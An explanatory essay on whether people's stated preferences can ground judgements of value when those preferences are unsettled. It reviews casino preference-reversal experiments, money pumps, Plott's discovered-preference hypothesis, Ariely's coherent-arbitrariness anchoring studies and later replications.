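# Whether stated preferences can ground values when people have not settled what they want

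## What unsettled preferences are and what they are asked to support

A stated preference is one that a person reports in answer to a question, rather than one that an observer infers from the person's behaviour. Economists use stated preferences to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air. Health services use them to help decide which treatments to fund, pollsters publish them as public opinion, and AI companies train language models on people's answers about which of two replies is better. All of these users assume that people already rank the options and that a well-worded question reveals the ranking. For more than fifty years, psychologists have collected evidence that this assumption often fails when the options are unfamiliar or involve values that people seldom have to weigh against each other. It is much less clear what the answers can justify when the assumption fails.

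Suppose an interviewer asks for the most you would pay each year, in extra tax, to protect a marsh you have never heard of. You have no figure in memory, but you can probably come up with one, such as forty dollars. That figure is your willingness to pay, the largest sum you say you would give up to get or keep something. Economists call a survey that asks for such sums under a described scenario a contingent valuation. They take your answer to report a preference, which is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. On this reading, you would rather pay thirty dollars and protect the marsh than keep the money and lose it, but you would rather lose the marsh than pay fifty. Being fond of marshes is not enough to count as a preference in this sense, because it doesn't settle whether fifty dollars is too much.

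We can ask three questions about any such answer: what preference, if any, the respondent had before the interview, what the answer supports, and what would make it support more. All three are hard to answer in the case of the marsh.

### Three ways for a preference to be unsettled

A preference is ill-formed if it contradicts the person's other preferences or changes with irrelevant features of the question. For example, *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, a paper on preference reversals in health economics, describes a patient who chooses surgery over physiotherapy when asked to pick between them but would pay more for physiotherapy. She has views about both treatments, but they do not form a single ranking.

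A preference is unformed when the person had not ranked the options before being asked. For example, if a cheese seller asks a traveller to pick between two unfamiliar cheeses, the traveller will point at one despite having had no preference between them a minute earlier.

In the unformulated case, the person cares about something relevant but has never put it into words or weighed it against other things. For example, a man who has visited his mother every Sunday for ten years might be offered a better job in a distant city. The visits matter a good deal to him, but he has never had to work out how much they matter compared with a higher salary. If a colleague asks him over lunch, his answer may well be wrong.

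This is a working distinction, not an established taxonomy, and one person can be in all three conditions about one marsh. It divides a group that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein treated as one in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), people who "do not know, or have difficulty appraising, what they want". The three psychologists were challenging what they called an article of faith among students of value: that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can draw out without altering them. When opinions are poorly thought out, they argued, the questioning itself strongly shapes the answer. It can confuse respondents, which adds random error. It can hint at a correct response, which pushes everyone's answers the same way. Or it can suggest a clarity that nobody has, which produces judgements more extreme than the person's thinking warrants. The marsh survey could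 easily have all three effects, through a vague word like "protect", a photograph of a heron on the cover, and a box for dollars and cents, respectively.

The distinction matters because the same answer can be sound in one respect and empty in another. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a 1979 experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that shows both. Respondents judged how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If respondents already held dollar values for these deaths, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but they were nearly the same. The multiplier for a death from alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which values the loss at about $910,000 or about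 $8,900 depending on the standard. Yet across the 34 causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94.

So the respondents agreed closely about which deaths were worse, and the dollar amounts were an artefact of the form. Gregory and his co-authors allow that there may be other explanations, such as that respondents might have treated the standard as the middle of a rating scale and ignored the money. On either explanation, the ordering of causes is usable but the price is not. They think the same is generally true of environmental goods. They describe a range from groceries, which people buy weekly and can price easily, through appliances, cars and houses, to wilderness and endangered species, where the link between value and money is so weak that it may not exist. People can still value goods at that end of the range strongly, but not in dollars.

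### What the standard theory assumes

Economic theory has a precise account of what a settled preference would be. It has four conditions:

- *Completeness.* For any two options x and y, the person ranks x above y, ranks y above x, or ranks them level.
- *Transitivity.* Whoever ranks x above y, and y above z, also ranks x above z.
- *Description invariance.* The ranking stays the same when the options come under a different but equivalent description.
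- *Procedure invariance.* Equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking.

Completeness and transitivity concern the ranking itself. When they hold over a finite set of options, an economist can give each option x a number u(x), its utility, such that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person ranks x above y. The invariance conditions require that the ranking not depend on how the question is asked. Slovic points out in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that preferences that vary across equivalent descriptions or procedures cannot be represented as the maximisation of utility, because each way of asking would need its own set of numbers. If forty dollars really is your limit for the marsh, you should vote yes in a referendum that would cost you thirty and no in one that would cost you fifty. Gamblers who choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other violate procedure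 invariance.

Ill-formed preferences violate transitivity or one of the invariance conditions. Unformed preferences violate completeness. A person with no ranking of two options can look indifferent between them, but the two states differ in how people respond when one option gets slightly better. Someone who ranks two jobs equally will take whichever one then offers an extra hundred dollars in salary, while someone with no ranking of them may still be unable to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who axiomatized expected utility theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

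Unformulated preferences fit the scheme badly because it contains only rankings, and the man with the Sunday visits has something that is not yet a ranking. Shiell, Hawe and Seymour (1997) made this complaint about health economics in *Values and preferences are not necessarily the same*. They observed that economists typically do not distinguish values from preferences and assume the right question will elicit either. They argued that people's values for something as basic as health are less differentiated than preferences, and must be constructed and clarified before anyone can elicit them.

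Health economists have tried to test whether preferences are complete, with mixed results. In *Are preferences over health states complete?*, Shiell, Seymour and colleagues (2000) objected to treating preferences as data that already exist and only need to be collected. They had 42 people value two states of ill health, then repeat the exercise seven weeks later. Most gave stable answers, but about a third changed theirs and suggested that the interview had prompted them to think more deeply about their values.

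Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues found less movement in *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (2006). Fifteen lay people valued 41 descriptions of illness using the standard gamble, which measures the risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health. They discussed each description together and could then revise their answers. They changed 16 of 441 answers (3.6 per cent), and the group's average moved by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

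That is good evidence against the idea that such answers are insubstantial, but weaker evidence that the rankings existed beforehand. The participants each had an hour's training in the method and gave a considered answer before any discussion began, so the result would be the same if they had made up a ranking on the spot and then stuck to it. They were also few and mostly well educated, and seven of the fifteen changed at least one answer. The study does support the practical claim that, for this kind of question, a short discussion among such people will not much alter the averages that health planners use.

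### Two senses of "ground"

Suppose a government protects the marsh because the total amount households say they would pay exceeds the cost of protection. The government is treating stated preferences as grounds for thinking that people will be better off. This might mean two different things.

In the constitutive sense, satisfying a person's preferences is what makes that person's life go well. Philosophers call these views preference satisfaction theories of welfare. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that a preference is satisfied when what the person wants happens, whether or not they feel anything about it. On these views, if you want the marsh to survive and it does, you are better off even if you never find out.

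Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the view that welfare is simply preference satisfaction. People do not always prefer what is in their own interest, and even when they aim at it, false beliefs may lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But Hausman and McPherson think welfare economics can survive this objection, because it only needs preferences to be evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, much as a thermometer reading indicates a fever. The attraction for policy-makers is that they can keep using preference data without first settling what a good life consists in.

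Unsettled preferences damage these two claims differently. An unformed preference is a problem for the constitutive claim because, if you had no ranking that involved the marsh, protecting it could not satisfy one. A defender can reply that you formed a ranking while answering, and that satisfying it counts like satisfying any other. This reply has some force, since many people discover an ambition because a friend asked the right question, and we don't think the ambition counts for less as a result. But if an equivalent question would have produced the opposite ranking, then which outcome is good for you depends on the interviewer's wording. It is very hard to believe that a developer who wants to drain the marsh could make draining it good for the neighbours by writing the questionnaire himself.

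Ill-formed preferences are, if anything, worse for the constitutive claim. If preferences constitute welfare, the patient who chooses surgery but pays more for physiotherapy would be better off with each treatment than with the other. Fumagalli notes that some inconsistencies of this sort go away if one describes the options more finely. But if "surgery, when choosing" and "surgery, when pricing" count as separate options, no pattern of answers could violate procedure invariance, and the condition becomes uninformative. Defenders of the claim more often respond that only informed preferences constitute welfare, meaning those a person would have with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Fumagalli defends a less demanding version that tolerates some ignorance and some inconsistency. Defenders of either version concede that a person's raw answers are not what constitutes welfare.

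Unsettled preferences weaken the evidential claim by degrees, because poor evidence can still be worth something. Your forty dollars may be poor evidence about the sum but decent evidence that you care about wetlands. The kind of error the question introduced also matters. Random errors caused by confusion will largely cancel out over a thousand respondents, but a hint that pushes all the answers upward will bias the result however many people the surveyor adds. Measuring that bias requires a way of telling how well off people are that does not rely on their stated preferences. Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even self-interested preferences have yet to be shown reliable enough as evidence of well-being. They are likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar questions, since a person who has never considered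 a matter is unlikely to be a good judge of it.

A settled preference can also be useless as evidence of the person's own welfare. Someone who would pay forty dollars for the sake of the herons, and has thought so for thirty years, meets all four conditions of the standard theory but fails Hausman and McPherson's condition about self-interest. The traveller at the cheese counter had no preference, but he may have pointed at the milder-looking cheese because he enjoys mild cheeses, and a surveyor could learn something about his welfare from that.

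### How much people bring to the question

How much this matters depends on how often people face a question without a settled view. Baruch Fischhoff, who co-wrote *Knowing What You Want*, described a range of positions on this in *Value Elicitation* (1991). At one end, the philosophy of articulated values holds that people can answer any value question, provided that it is clear and they have reason to be truthful. At the other end, the philosophy of basic values holds that people have only a few general values, plus settled views on the few matters that life has made them think through, and must infer everything else. Between the two are partial perspectives, which hold that people have stable, moderately complex views that help them begin to answer a hard question but don't fully settle it.

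His own later writing leans towards the basic-values end. People "cannot know what they want in all possible situations", he wrote in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues are available. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides the work into four parts: somebody has to specify the question, and the respondent has to understand its terms, derive a specific value from more general ones, and express it in a form that others can use. The marsh survey could go wrong at any of them. You might take "protect" to mean a fence, reason badly from caring about birds to caring about this marsh, or do all of that well and still not know how to put the result in dollars.

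Nobody has to hold one philosophy for every topic. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values when a matter is familiar, simple and uncontroversial and affects them personally. He thought the choice of method should depend on the consequences of a wrong guess. For example, one might not send a survey researcher to find out how acutely ill people weigh medical procedures, or a philosopher to help shoppers choose a toothpaste. In practice, investigators tend to adopt the philosophy they were trained in. Burrows and Brown (2017) traced this "continuum of philosophies" through cognitive psychology, survey research, decision analysis and economics. These disciplines design their studies differently as a result and frequently reach different conclusions, and Burrows and Brown had little hope that they would learn from each other.

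The best-known statement of the disagreement is a baseball story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told in 1990, and that Slovic put at the head of his review. Three umpires explain how they call pitches, and Tversky and Thaler matched each umpire to a view of values. The first calls them as he sees them. On the matching view, values exist as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which matches the view that people commonly construct their values while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought this last view fitted the research best. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever considerations the question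 brings to mind.

Taken literally, the last umpire overstates the case. The respondents in the 1979 experiment had no dollar figure until they gave one, but their ordering of the 34 causes of death hardly depended on the form, so at least part of their answer existed before they were asked. The comparison also misleads about grounding, because the rules of baseball give an umpire the authority to settle whether a pitch was a strike, while no rule gives an interviewer's wording authority over what is good for the person answering. If the answer has authority of its own, that authority has to come from what the person cared about beforehand or from the care with which they worked the answer out.

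## Casino gamblers who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Few people have any practice at pricing a marsh, so their shaky answers are not surprising. Bets should be easier to price, since a bet on a roulette wheel has exact odds and payoffs. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a ten-week experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Players bet their own money in a game run by a professional dealer. Forty-four people finished at least one game, which took one to four hours. Seven were dealers in the city, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

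In the first part of the game, players chose between bets shown in pairs. In the second, they saw the same bets one at a time and stated the smallest number of chips for which they would sell each one. Slovic gives a typical pair in his review:

- *The safer bet:* an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- *The long shot:* a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

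The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. To find it, we multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

- Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips.
- Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips.

Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore be indifferent between them, and players did choose the two bets about equally often. Their prices were split much less evenly. Of the players who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher selling price on the long shot, a pattern called a preference reversal. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times and then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher in only 25 of 255 cases (10%).

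Players had a reason to state honest prices. After a player named a price for a bet, the dealer spun the wheel to get a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to you. If you ask for 14 and the offer is 12, you have to play a bet you would rather have sold. If you ask for 5 and the offer is 6, you have to sell the bet for less than it is worth to you.

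Some players might have haggled anyway, or asked for high prices because they enjoyed playing. Lichtenstein and Slovic could check this because half of their bets were unfavourable, and players could pay to get rid of those. A player who enjoyed playing would pay little to avoid a bet. But in 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the unfavourable long shot over its partner, they then offered more to get rid of the long shot than to get rid of the partner. This result is less secure than the main one, because the researchers had to exclude 182 of the 530 pairs of prices for unfavourable bets, mostly pairs with one positive and one negative price. The stakes were also modest. Nobody used the $1 or $5 chips on offer, and most games used five-cent chips.

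### Why a reversal conflicts with the standard theory

Write S for the safer bet and L for the long shot, and c(S) and c(L) for the player's prices. A player who reverses has chosen S over L, but c(L) is greater than c(S). The argument in Slovic's review then runs as follows:

1. Suppose procedure invariance holds, so that pricing and choosing reveal the same ranking. Then the player is indifferent between each bet and its price: c(S) is level with S, and L is level with c(L).
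2. The player ranks S above L, because he chose it.
3. He ranks c(L) above c(S), because he prefers more chips to fewer.
4. Putting these together, c(S) is level with S, which is above L, which is level with c(L), which is above c(S).

The chain starts and ends with the same sum, and a transitive ranking cannot place a sum above itself. So the player's preferences are intransitive, the assumption in step 1 is false, or both.

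Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed how such a player could lose money. Suppose he prefers the safer bet but prices it at 9 chips and the long shot at 14, and will trade at those prices. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 14 chips, swaps it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back for 9. She has both bets again and he has lost five chips, though neither bet has been played. Theorists call this a money pump because she can repeat it for as long as he keeps trading.

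The two psychologists gave 14 students careful instructions, let them reconsider every answer twice, and played the bets for money. Eleven of the students reversed and took part in an interview afterwards. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything because their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. The interviewer's comments became more directive the longer a student held out, so some of the nine who changed an answer may have been giving in rather than finding out what they wanted.

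In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 173 students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and it was just as high when students went on to put a higher price on the other bet. This suggests that the gamblers were not choosing more or less at random between bets they barely distinguished, which would have made their preferences unformed rather than contradictory.

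The derivation leaves open whether intransitivity or procedure invariance is to blame. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. For our player, with prices of 9 and 14, the sum might be 11 chips. He has already chosen the safer bet over the long shot, and he now chooses between 11 chips and each bet:

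- If he takes the long shot over 11 chips, and 11 chips over the safer bet, his choices go round in a circle. They are intransitive even though no prices are involved.
- If he takes 11 chips over the long shot, he has overpriced the long shot, since he said it was worth 14.
- If he takes the safer bet over 11 chips, he has underpriced the safer bet, since he said it was worth 9.

The last two can occur together. People in the experiment reversed between 40% and 50% of the time, and only about 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) also concluded that intransitive choice is not the main cause, using a model in which people's preferences can vary randomly from moment to moment.

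"Overpricing" here means only that the price is high compared with the same person's choices. As Slovic points out, it doesn't follow that the choices reflect the person's true preference and the prices are mistaken.

### Why prices favour the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a player setting a price starts from the prize, which, unlike the odds, is also a number of chips, and adjusts downward for everything else, usually by too little. This causes only a small error for the safer bet, where the player has to get from 12 chips to about 9, but a larger one for the long shot, where he starts from 79. A player choosing between the two bets has no such starting point and can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes.

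Their 1971 data fit this account well. In one experiment, students judged 49 pairs of bets. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. One student defended his price for a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning by saying that the price was less than half the prize. When the experimenter mentioned the odds, he admitted that he hadn't thought about them when setting the price, though he had looked at them when choosing.

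Slovic and two colleagues later generalised the idea into the compatibility hypothesis, under which a feature of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. If this is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic's team tested this with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, and reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24%. Reversals should also occur when the options carry no risk. Tversky and his colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time.

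The 24% that remained suggests that a shared scale is only part of the explanation. People who have to choose may also look for a reason, and favour whichever option is better on the most important feature. Slovic reports an experiment by Irwin and colleagues (1993) in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way. If a government wanted to know whether its citizens valued clean air more than computers, the answer would depend on whether it asked them to choose or to name prices.

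### Attempts to remove the effect

Economists had good reason to hope that the psychologists had made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. One was that subjects might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, so economists ran the sessions. Grether and Plott also offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and controlled for bargaining habits and the order of the tasks. The reversals persisted. Other economists raised the payoffs, and one, Reilly, put the money on the desk in front of the subject. He found a somewhat lower rate of reversals but conceded that the effect was real.

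Repeated markets did more to reduce reversals. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which Chu and Chu (1990) made people who reversed go through the losing trades of a money pump. These people soon stopped reversing, even with new bets. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) ran repeated auctions and told people the result of each round immediately. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the remaining reversals were no longer mostly in one direction. Five rounds did not have the same result when people instead priced bets individually against random offers, as in the casino.

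Plott drew an optimistic conclusion from results of this kind. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first, and learn them through practice and feedback. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain that if he is right, reversals would be errors in stating a preference and would not contradict the standard theory. Surveys such as contingent valuation might then work better if they gave respondents practice.

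The rival reading is that people in markets learn to be consistent without discovering preferences they already had. Our player can escape the money pump by cutting his price for the long shot to 8 chips, or by keeping his prices and choosing the long shot. Either change makes him consistent, but they produce opposite rankings, so consistency alone can't show that he has found the ranking he had all along. *Preference Discovery*, a paper on how people learn their own tastes, makes a similar point within Plott's framework. It argues that choices can settle into a stable ranking that is still not the person's underlying one, and that the mistake can last a lifetime. It also uses Braga and Starmer's distinction between institutional learning, which is about one's circumstances, and value learning, which is about one's own tastes. Learning that inconsistent traders lose money is only institutional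 learning.

The direction in which people change gives Plott some support. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that people who had been through a money pump mainly lowered their prices for long shots, as one would expect if they had overpriced them to begin with. The change even carried over to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But prices for long shots also have the most room to fall. And in a later study, Cherry and Shogren got the same changes just by describing money pumps to people who never lost anything. It looks to me more like those people were heeding a warning than discovering what they wanted.

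Repeated auctions in which nobody runs a money pump provide better evidence. If practice uncovers real values, each person's bids should move towards what the good is worth to that person. Loomes and his colleagues suggest that when people have imprecise preferences, their bids instead move towards the last price the market announced, even if that price contains no information about the good. They call this shaping, and in 2003 they reported direct evidence of it from repeated auctions for lotteries. In an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001), groups of ten bid for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid set the price, the announced price was near the top of the range, and bids rose from round to round. When the ninth-highest bid set the price, bids fell. A mug is worth the same to its buyer under either rule, so it is hard to see how both groups could have been discovering its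 value.

Shaping may also explain part of Cox and Grether's result. In their auctions, the second-lowest asking price set the market price, which would tend to lower asking prices, and prices for long shots could fall the most. In their data, people's asking prices followed earlier market prices.

Loomes and his colleagues tried to remove this pull by running auctions in which the median bid or asking price set the market price. They had 175 students trade two bets, an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18, over six rounds, and then choose between them. Going by first-round selling prices, 49 students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round, the figures were 42 and 19, so the total rose slightly, from 59 to 61. Reversals based on buying prices hardly changed either. Yet the six rounds considerably narrowed the gap between what students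 would pay for a bet and what they would accept for it, so the market evidently could change their behaviour.

A defender of Plott can reply that only some errors cost traders money. Someone who values a bet at £3 but asks for £6 loses nothing when the market price is £2, because she wouldn't have sold at that price anyway. On this view, the traders who matter are those whose bids set the price, and there were too few reversals among them for a useful statistical test. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does make it risky to assume that a respondent with some practice is now reporting a preference she had from the start.

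The casino players clearly had some preferences already, since they liked good odds and large prizes, and Loomes and Pogrebna found that people are quite regular within each kind of task. But many of the players had no settled view of how much prize money was worth giving up for better odds. This makes a price a poor guide to a choice. Players put the higher price on the long shot in 415 of the 484 favourable pairs. They had chosen it in 55% of those cases, but they had also chosen it in 53% of all the pairs. Knowing which bet a player priced higher would therefore have barely helped anyone guess his choice, even though the options were simple, the money was his own, and he had volunteered to gamble.

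## Prices that follow a random number

Comparing the gamblers' choices with their prices showed that those who reversed had contradicted themselves. People can also lack a settled price without contradicting themselves. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, so that a number ending in 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they wrote down the most they would pay for each product.

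The students could end up buying one of the products with their own money. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the maximum price would count, and the maximum price then faced a random price, much as in the casino, so nobody gained by misstating it. These are the average bids, with the students sorted into fifths by their two digits:

| Digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Trackball | Keyboard | Design book | Chocolates |
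|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | $8.64 | $16.09 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | $11.82 | $26.82 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Third fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | $13.45 | $29.27 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | $21.18 | $34.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | $26.18 | $55.64 | $30.00 | $20.64 |

For every product, the fifth of participants with the highest numbers bid between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the fifth with the lowest. Psychologists call this anchoring. After people consider a number, their next numerical answer shifts towards it.

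The students agreed much more about how the products compared. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The relative prices were also similar, with the lowest fifth willing to pay 36% more for the rare wine than for the average one and the highest fifth 35% more.

### An arbitrary level with sensible proportions

Ariely and his co-authors call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The level of a person's prices is arbitrary, because an irrelevant number can raise or lower all of them together, but the prices still differ from one another in sensible ways.

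Their explanation is that shoppers have only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student's digits are 25, and she might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Neither range settles whether she should buy at $25. If she says yes to the average bottle, for whatever reason, the rare bottle must then be worth more than $25 to her, and she will price both bottles to fit that answer.

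The students may have been guessing at the wine's shop price, however, so the researchers turned to something with no market price, a 30-second high-pitched scream. They played it over headphones to 132 people, mostly MIT students, and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. People first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, in about the same ratios, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

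Another experiment suggests that the first answer matters most. Forty-four students priced three different sounds. Before each sound, they answered a question that mentioned a price, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others. By the third sound, everybody had seen all three figures, but those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45. The order should have made no difference if students had simply treated the figures as information.

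Auctions did not remove the effect of the starting number either. When students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that started from 10 cents did not converge with groups that started from a dollar. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups.

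In an experiment with 90 students, those with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear the sound, and those with low numbers demanded $3.55. But their numbers made no detectable difference to how they ranked the sound against nuisances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The students apparently knew how annoying the sound was but not how many dollars that came to, much as people in the 1979 experiment could rank causes of death but not price them.

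The effect also appeared when no money was involved. The researchers asked 59 people to trade time listening to the sound against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People whose opening question mentioned one minute of sound would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those whose question mentioned three minutes would listen for up to 162. They seem to have lacked a rate of exchange between two unlike things.

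### Why consistent answers don't reveal an earlier preference

Imagine that Ana and Ben have identical tastes and no price in mind for wine. By chance, a seller first asks Ana about a plain bottle at $10 and Ben about the same bottle at $30. Both say yes, and both treat the figure as what the bottle is worth to them. Their later answers might look like this:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay for the plain bottle | $10 | $30 |
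| Most they would pay for a better bottle | $15 | $45 |
| Most they would pay for the best bottle | $20 | $60 |
| Bottles they would buy at $12 each | 2 | 3 |
| Bottles they would buy at $25 each | 0 | 3 |
| Bottles they would buy at $50 each | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben both rank the bottles in the same order, would pay 50% more for the better bottle, and buy less as the price rises. Their rankings are complete and transitive, and an economist could fit a utility function to either column. But if the seller had started Ana at $30, she would have given Ben's answers. This violates procedure invariance, and no check on Ana's answers could reveal the violation, because they conflict with answers she never gave.

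So consistency is poor evidence that a preference existed beforehand. People with settled prices will put a higher price on the better bottle, but so will people who make up their first price and remember it. As Ariely and colleagues point out, a shopper who remembered every earlier choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, however she had made the first choice. They credit the economist Gary Becker with the related observation, in 1962, that even consumers who chose at random from what they could afford would, taken together, buy less of a good when its price rose.

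Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones, because a preference reversal shows that no single ranking produced both answers. Consistency alone doesn't show that a person had a value beforehand. To test that, a researcher has to vary the starting point, either between comparable groups or with the same person after enough time to forget. The same limit applies when AI developers check whether their paid raters agree with themselves.

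A defender of prior preferences can reply that those preferences must at least have determined the proportions. This is plausible for the sounds, since a minute of screaming is worse than ten seconds of it. It is less convincing for the wine, because the descriptions made the better bottle so obvious that a student who had never tasted either could have ranked them.

### Paying to hear poetry, or being paid

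Even if the price people put on a thing is arbitrary, they may still know whether they want it at all. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) tested this too. The title refers to Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom makes whitewashing a fence look like such a privilege that his friends pay to take over.

The experimenters told 146 students at Berkeley that their professor, Ariely, would give a fifteen-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half the students whether, hypothetically, they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. In the first group, 3% said they would pay, while 59% of the second group said they would attend for the money. The students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those first asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those first asked about being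 paid.

In a second experiment, at MIT, students put a price on one, three and six minutes of poetry. Those who had first considered paying $10 were on average willing to pay, and offered more for longer readings. Those who had first considered receiving $10 wanted compensation, and asked for more for longer readings. Each group's prices were coherent, but the groups disagreed about whether listening to the poetry was good or bad.

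Students might have taken the question as a clue to how good the reading would be, so in the third experiment 81 students heard a minute of the reading first. Both questions appeared on the same page, and the last digit of a student's social security number determined which one to answer. This time 49% of the "pay" group would attend for free, compared with 9% of the "be paid" group.

These results make stated preferences harder to use as a guide to welfare. If a respondent merely states too high a price for a good, a planner who gives it to her has still given her something she wants. But the planner cannot be sure of that if the opening question determines whether she wants the good.

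But the students may still have had some attitude to the reading. In the third experiment, both groups needed payment on average to attend, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other, so most students probably had a mild aversion that the question could strengthen or weaken. Their answers depended on whether the question was about paying or being paid, but not on the size of the digit. The experimenters had also deliberately chosen an ambiguous experience. They concede that some experiences are clearly good or bad, but argue that marriages, jobs and holidays mix good and bad in ways that may make them even harder to assess than a poetry reading.

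### How well the effect has held up

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the original result. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports four laboratory experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, using computer-generated random numbers. In the original, the correlation between a student's number and their bid ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. When Fudenberg's team asked 78 students what they would pay for similar goods, all six correlations were close to zero. Students with numbers in the top fifth bid $28.31 for a keyboard, compared with $30.70 for those in the bottom fifth.

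Selling prices followed the random number only slightly more closely, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21 in one experiment. But for every product, people with the highest fifth of numbers asked for more than people with the lowest fifth, and the three economists concluded that anchoring is real but small. They found no anchoring for simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and suggested that it disappears when people are familiar with what they are pricing. An earlier experiment had found a strong effect (a correlation of 0.45) for a hypothetical and much more awkward lottery, with a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50.

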